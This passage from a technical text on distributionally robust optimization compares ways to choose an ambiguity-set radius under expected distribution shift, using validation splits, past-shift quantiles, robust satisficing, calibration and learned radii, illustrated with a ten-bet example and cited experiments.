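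The robust versions did better on average, but not in every case. For a model trained in Massachusetts and used in Michigan, the pretrained model had a worst-group accuracy of 71.9 percent, and the two robust versions had 66.4 and 70.5 percent. For a model trained and used in Massachusetts, the pretrained model reached 77.0 percent and the robust versions 70.9 and 72.8 percent. In Arizona, the robust versions raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9 percent to about 70. They helped most where the pretrained model had low accuracy on one group, and selecting on estimated groups did not prevent the losses elsewhere.

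## Ways to choose a radius when a shift is expected

A random split of the training data contains no information about a coming shift. A user who expects one can instead base the radius on data from different conditions, a record of earlier changes, or a judgement about how large a change to prepare for.

### Validation data that differ on purpose

The simplest method is cross-validation with a split that reflects the expected shift. The user trains on earlier data and validates on later data, or trains at some sites and validates at others, and keeps the radius with the lowest validation loss. If the concern is that the model neglects a group, the user scores each radius by the model's performance on its worst group, which made a large difference on CelebA. The method requires only a date, site or group label for each observation.

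When the mean of the ten bets shrank steadily, holding out the last 20 samples gave a suitable radius on average, about 0.35. But the radius chosen from a single data set has a standard deviation of more than 0.2, so it could easily be 0.1 or 0.6. Validating on several later periods in turn reduces this noise but includes older changes that may no longer be typical. Splitting by site is similarly limited, because a data set with 50,000 patients from five hospitals contains only five examples of moving to a new hospital.

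Without such data, a user can reweight the observations to imitate a shift. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) did this to test prediction intervals on nine regression data sets. They split each data set at random into thirds, fitted a random forest on the first, and used the second to set intervals meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. On the last third, they gave more weight to observations at one end of the direction in which the predictors vary most. Even with mild reweighting, the intervals often contained the outcome less than 95 percent of the time, sometimes far less.

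Reweighting the validation samples can also tune a radius. In the ten-bet example, weighting each validation sample by exp(−a⟨u, ξ⟩) lowers the average profit along the chosen direction u by about a. The holdout radius was the training profit per unit staked minus the validation profit, so it rises by about a, which is the shift the user put in. Reweighting is more useful for complicated costs, where a user may be able to describe a change in the data without knowing what radius it requires.

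### A high quantile of past shifts

If the data cover many periods, the user can measure how far the distribution moved from each period to the next and set the radius near the largest of these shifts. If the next shift is equally likely to take any place when ranked by size with the past ones, the largest of n past shifts is at least as large as the next one with probability n/(n + 1). Reaching 90 percent confidence therefore takes 9 past shifts, and 95 percent takes 19.

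Sampling noise inflates the measured shifts. If the mean of the ten bets never moves and the user compares the sample means of successive periods with 100 draws each, the distance between two means averages 0.44, and its 95th percentile is 0.61. A user who took 0.61 as the radius would have an average excess cost of 0.18, compared with 0.05 for SAA. Subtracting the expected noise, 0.2, from each squared distance corrects for this on average. Noise inflates the Wasserstein distance between the samples themselves even more, since two samples of 100 from the same distribution are on average at least 2.3 apart.

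Cauchois and colleagues use an estimated shift size to widen a model's prediction intervals without changing the model. They develop estimators of the shift to expect and prove that these are consistent, but they call the methodology "well-motivated, but still heuristic". Given a radius, they look for a threshold that prediction errors stay below with probability at least 95 percent under every distribution in a φ-divergence ball of that radius. They prove that this threshold is a percentile of the original errors above the 95th.

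For a χ²-ball of radius ε, the formula of Hu and colleagues for classification errors applies again. A threshold that fails with probability p on the original distribution has a worst failure rate of p + √(εp(1 − p)). A shift of 0.5 in the mean of a Gaussian with unit variance has a χ²-divergence of 0.28. With ε = 0.28, a worst failure rate of 5 percent requires p = 0.0067, so the user would set the threshold at the 99.3rd percentile instead of the 95th.

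With 100 observed errors, the 99.3rd percentile is the largest one, and the theorem of Cauchois and colleagues guarantees 93.7 percent coverage instead of 95. If the true shift is twice as large as assumed, this threshold still gives at least 88.7 percent coverage. The ordinary 95th percentile could fail a third of the time.

The ball is still more cautious than this shift requires. If the errors are standard Gaussian and their mean rises by 0.5, the 95th percentile moves from 1.64 to 2.14, while the ball gives a threshold of 2.47. The extra 0.33 protects against other distributions in the ball, which the user may not expect to encounter.

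### A cost target instead of a radius

Some users find it easier to decide how much cost they can accept than how far a distribution might move. Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, starts from a target cost T. It chooses the decision x with the smallest number k for which

E_Q[h(x, ξ)] ≤ T + k · W(Q, P̂_N) for every distribution Q.

The expected cost under Q may exceed the target T by at most k times the distance between Q and the data, where k is called the fragility. T cannot be below the lowest average cost achievable on the data, so users often set it to that minimum plus a tolerance s. A larger tolerance allows a less fragile decision.

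For the ten bets, the cost has slope ‖x‖ in ξ, so k must be at least ‖x‖. The problem is then to find the shortest x whose average cost on the data is within s of the minimum. That average cost exceeds the minimum by exactly ‖x − ξ̄‖²/2, so x can be any point within √(2s) of ξ̄, and the shortest such point is the sample mean shortened by √(2s). This is the DRO decision with radius

ε = √(2s).

A user who agrees to give up 10 percent of the estimated profit sets s to a tenth of ‖ξ̄‖²/2, which cuts every stake by 32 percent. The radius is then about 0.33 at N = 100 and stays near 0.32 as the sample grows, because the target is based on the user's preference about cost, not on sampling error. The average excess cost is 0.073 if nothing changes, compared with 0.050 for SAA, and 0.040 if the mean halves, compared with 0.175 for SAA.

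Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result that the two methods share one family of solutions for a broad class of convex problems, so the methods differ in how the user picks from that family. The methods also have different bounds on the excess cost after a shift. The satisficing bound multiplies the whole distance of the shift by k, which is at most the steepness L, whereas the bound for a ball subtracts up to ε from that distance. The penalty for satisficing is s.

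### When the guessed shift is wrong

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues base both on the same guess about the shift. The radius in DRO is the guessed distance, and the target in satisficing is the cost the SAA decision would have if the guessed shift occurred.

We can do the same for the ten bets. Suppose the user expects the bets to become less profitable and guesses that the mean will shorten by t. The SAA decision would then cost t‖ξ̄‖ more than it appears to, so we set the tolerance to this amount. Satisficing gives the same decision as a ball of radius √(2t‖ξ̄‖). The table shows average excess costs at N = 100 when the mean actually shortens by 0.5.

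| Guessed shift | DRO, with the guess as radius | Satisficing | Radius equivalent to satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.148 | 0.043 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.019 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.110 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.098 | 0.125 | no bets |

Satisficing does better than the ball when the guess is far too small, but the ball does better once the guess reaches about two-thirds of the true shift. If the guess is twice the true shift, the ball also leads to almost no bets.

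Satisficing does better at the top of the table because it hedges more for the same guess. The tolerance grows in proportion to t, and shortening the stakes by ε uses up only ε²/2 of it, so a small guess allows a large cut. The extra hedging hurts if no shift occurs. With a guess of 0.1, satisficing then has an average excess cost of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the ball.

The theory of Li and colleagues shows the same pattern. When the guess is well below the true shift, satisficing has the better bound, because the true distribution lies outside the ball. Once the ball is large enough to contain it, the shift term disappears from the DRO bound but remains in the satisficing bound. But the DRO penalty keeps growing as the ball grows, because DRO guards against the worst distribution at the guessed distance rather than the expected one.

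One comparison of DRO and satisficing used a newsvendor problem with two products whose demands average 50 units each, with a standard deviation of 2. An unsold unit costs 1, and a missing unit costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. Both methods considered only Gaussian demands with a shifted mean, because an unrestricted 1-Wasserstein ball would give the same order as SAA. When only the size of the shift was known and its direction was random, DRO generally did better than satisficing, which did worse than SAA overall.

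In a second test, the direction of the shift was known, its true size was 16, and the guesses ranged from a third of that to four times that. When demand rose mainly for the second product, satisficing could beat DRO at the low guesses, and DRO did better at guesses above the true size until its costs began to climb. When demand rose mainly for the first product, both methods did badly at high guesses, and satisficing began to do badly at lower guesses than DRO did. The capacity limit helps explain this. By our calculation, the SAA order already uses about 103 of the 105 units available, so protecting the product whose shortages cost more mostly means ordering less of the other.

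Li and colleagues' larger test is a lot-sizing problem with ten stores. Each store orders up to 40 units of stock before it sees its demand, which averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 7. Afterwards the stores can ship stock to each other or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Li and colleagues tested advance-order prices of 5, 10 and 20. The true shift had length 4 across the ten stores, or about 1.3 extra units per store if spread evenly. They evaluated every decision on 1,000 draws of the shifted demand.

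When the guess was below 4, both robust methods generally had a lower average cost than SAA, and satisficing beat DRO if the guess was far too low. When the guess was above 4, the result depended on the advance price. At a price of 5, DRO ordered so much that it cost substantially more than both satisficing and SAA. Its emergency and shipping costs were already near zero, so additional stock saved almost nothing. At higher prices, DRO ordered more cautiously and could cost less than satisficing, whose orders rose steadily with the guess.

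The prices explain much of this. Without shipping between stores, the best advance order before the shift is about 27 units per store at a price of 5 and 17 at a price of 20. Filling all ten stores costs 2,000 at the low price, about 660 more than the best order, and 8,000 at the high price. At the low price, excess stock looks like an inexpensive way to guard against shortages, so a large ball leads to a much larger order.

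Satisficing also generally had a lower 95th percentile of total cost than DRO at all three prices, including where DRO was competitive on average. Repeating the experiment with a true shift of 3 gave broadly the same results.

### Radii that make the certificate hold at a stated rate

A user who cares about the certificate can tune the radius until the certificate bounds the cost on recent data with a chosen frequency. This method resembles the bootstrap procedure from the portfolio simulation, but the validation data come from the conditions in which the user will apply the decision.

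*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) combines this tuning with a correction of the ball itself. The ball surrounds a model's predicted distribution for the outcome. For each held-out outcome, the method computes the probability that the model gave to values at or below it. These probabilities spread evenly between zero and one if the model is right, while bunching near one means that outcomes tend to be higher than predicted. The method estimates how the probabilities are distributed and uses this to move the whole ball, including its center, towards the outcomes that occur.

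Moving the center of the ball to correct for an expected shift reduces the radius it needs. In one simulation, the average outcome is about 0.42 in the training data and 0.57 after the shift. A ball around the old forecast needs a radius of about 0.15 to contain the new distribution, however much data the user has. If the user moves the center, the radius only has to cover the error left by that correction.

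In the simulations, the radius was chosen to target 90 percent coverage, using 500 validation outcomes from the new conditions in 50 batches of ten. The corrected method generally had lower regret with more calibration samples. Retraining the forecasting model eventually matched it when the only problem was the shifted average, but not when the model had the wrong shape.

Zhou and colleagues also planned for power outages, using records from an Indianapolis utility for 2014 to 2024. They fitted a forecasting model to the first three years, then made a decision every month from January 2017, setting the radius to give 90 percent coverage over the previous 12 months. Standard Wasserstein DRO around the fixed forecast grew more conservative over time. The corrected methods had lower and steadier regret over most of the period, including for the most severe outages.

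They caution that covering the average loss of a group of outcomes does not mean the ambiguity set contains the distribution. The coverage rate also depends on the size of the groups. In the ten-bet example with no shift, a radius of about 0.21 makes the certificate exceed the average cost of 100 fresh draws 90 percent of the time. For groups of ten draws, the same rate requires a radius of 0.49, because the average of ten draws is noisier. A rolling window also reacts with a delay, since the old conditions take 12 months to drop out of the calibration data after a sudden change.

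Another approach is to calibrate the radius on invented distributions. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the possible outcomes into regions, each with its own radius. They choose the radii so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution at a stated rate over a class of distributions picked beforehand. Because they know every distribution in the class, they can check containment directly. The stated rate holds only for that class, and they leave theoretical finite-sample guarantees to later work. A user worried about a shift could include shifted distributions in the class, but would have to decide which ones.

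### Radii learned with the decision rule

The radius can also depend on current conditions. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to choose a radius each day for a portfolio of 20 large American stocks. The training loss penalizes each unit by which the forecast error exceeds the radius nine times as heavily as each unit by which it falls short, which pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of the error. Other terms in the loss reward small radii and good investment results.

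Guo trained on 1,129 days, tuned on the next 410 and tested on the last 515. The fixed radius is the one that did best on the 410 tuning days.

| Method | Average radius | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without robustness | none | −25.2% |
| Equal weights | none | 6.9% |
| Fixed radius | 35.4 | 27.5% |
| Learned radius | 24.3 | 26.3% |

Robustness made a large difference here, but learning the radius did not. The two robust portfolios had almost the same volatility, about 19 percent a year, which over roughly two years leaves an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points in each annual return. The learned radius was a third smaller on average and rose in volatile periods, as intended.

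The forecast error also stayed within the learned radius on only 76 percent of test days, short of the 90 percent calibration target. Guo attributes the gap to the terms that favor performance and small radii, but removing the size penalty or the final training on investment results left the figure at about 75 percent. A change in the market between the calibration and test periods would produce the same shortfall and seems at least as plausible an explanation.

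In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) use two nested optimization problems to learn several radii at once for classifiers judged by their performance on the worst group. The inner problem fits the classifier's final layer to the worst group in the training data, given the current radii. The outer problem adjusts the radii and the rest of the network to minimize the loss on the worst group in the validation data.

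A grid search over a separate radius for each group quickly becomes impractical, since ten candidate values for each of four groups would require training 10,000 models. Earlier work instead set each group's radius in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the group. That rule makes sense for sampling error, but a group's size does not determine how much its members will change. Shen and colleagues avoid both the grid search and the 1/√n rule. They prove guarantees comparable to those of a full grid search and report significantly better worst-group predictions when both the group proportions and the data within groups shift.

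The method needs validation data with group labels. One version works even when only a small part of the training data has these labels. The outer problem also trains much of the network on the validation data, so an unbiased estimate of performance requires a third data set.

### Choosing by judgement from a published curve

An analyst can compute the decision at many radii, report the loss at each, and let whoever bears the consequences choose the radius. Gotoh and colleagues' mean-variance frontier is one example of this approach. When a shift is expected, the analyst can report each decision's loss under present conditions alongside its loss in one or more shift scenarios.

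For ambiguity sets that have no radius, such as the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance, Tsang and Shehadeh's weight θ can serve as one. They prove that the sets grow steadily with θ whenever the original set contains every mixture of the empirical distribution with any of that set's members. They also show that the optimal value changes continuously with θ.

The table gives a curve of this kind for the ten bets at N = 100. For each radius, the last column gives the probability of a halving that would make that radius the best choice if the only other possibility were no change.

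| Radius | Excess cost, no shift | Excess cost, mean halves | Probability of a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.046 | 0.130 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.101 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 34% |
| 0.33 | 0.076 | 0.043 | 51% |
| 0.43 | 0.105 | 0.024 | 72% |
| 0.565 | 0.161 | 0.015 | 100% |

Comparing neighboring rows shows the tradeoff. Moving from a radius of 0.087 to 0.15 raises the cost by 0.002 if nothing changes and lowers it by 0.028 if the mean halves, which is worthwhile for anyone who takes a halving at all seriously. Moving from 0.43 to 0.565 raises the cost by 0.056 if nothing changes and lowers it by only 0.009 if the mean halves, so it makes sense only for someone almost certain of the halving. The choice between 0.15 and 0.43 is a matter of judgement.

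Cross-validation can provide the first cost column, up to a constant. The second depends entirely on the scenario, and a different scenario can reverse the advice. If the mean grows by half instead of halving, increasing the radius from 0.087 to 0.15 raises the excess cost from 0.213 to 0.245. A curve that shows only the halving makes a larger radius appear to have almost no downside.

Users who do not want to name a probability can ask how far the mean would have to move before the bets lose money. Based on estimates from a typical sample, the SAA stakes break even when the mean moves 0.52 in the worst direction. This distance increases to 0.65 at a radius of 0.25 and to 0.74 at a radius of 0.43. The user then only has to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible. The real margins are somewhat smaller because of sampling error.

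### Changes that are not in the record

Later validation periods, past-shift quantiles, rolling calibration and learned radii all use shifts already in the data to predict the next one. Suppose that past changes never shortened the mean of the ten bets by more than 0.1. A user who prepares for a shortening of 0.1 chooses a radius of 0.18. If the mean then halves, the average excess cost is 0.088, compared with 0.130 at the ordinary tuned radius and 0.015 at the right radius.

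A person can know about changes that have no precedent in the data, such as a new competitor or a planned replacement of hospital scanners. But nobody can validate that judgement before the change happens, and the comparison of guesses above shows how much an error can cost. Choosing a cost target instead of a radius does not avoid the problem, because every target implies a radius. In the ten-bet example, giving up 10 percent of the estimated profit corresponds to a radius of about 0.33, which is the best choice only for someone who thinks the mean is as likely to halve as to stay the same.
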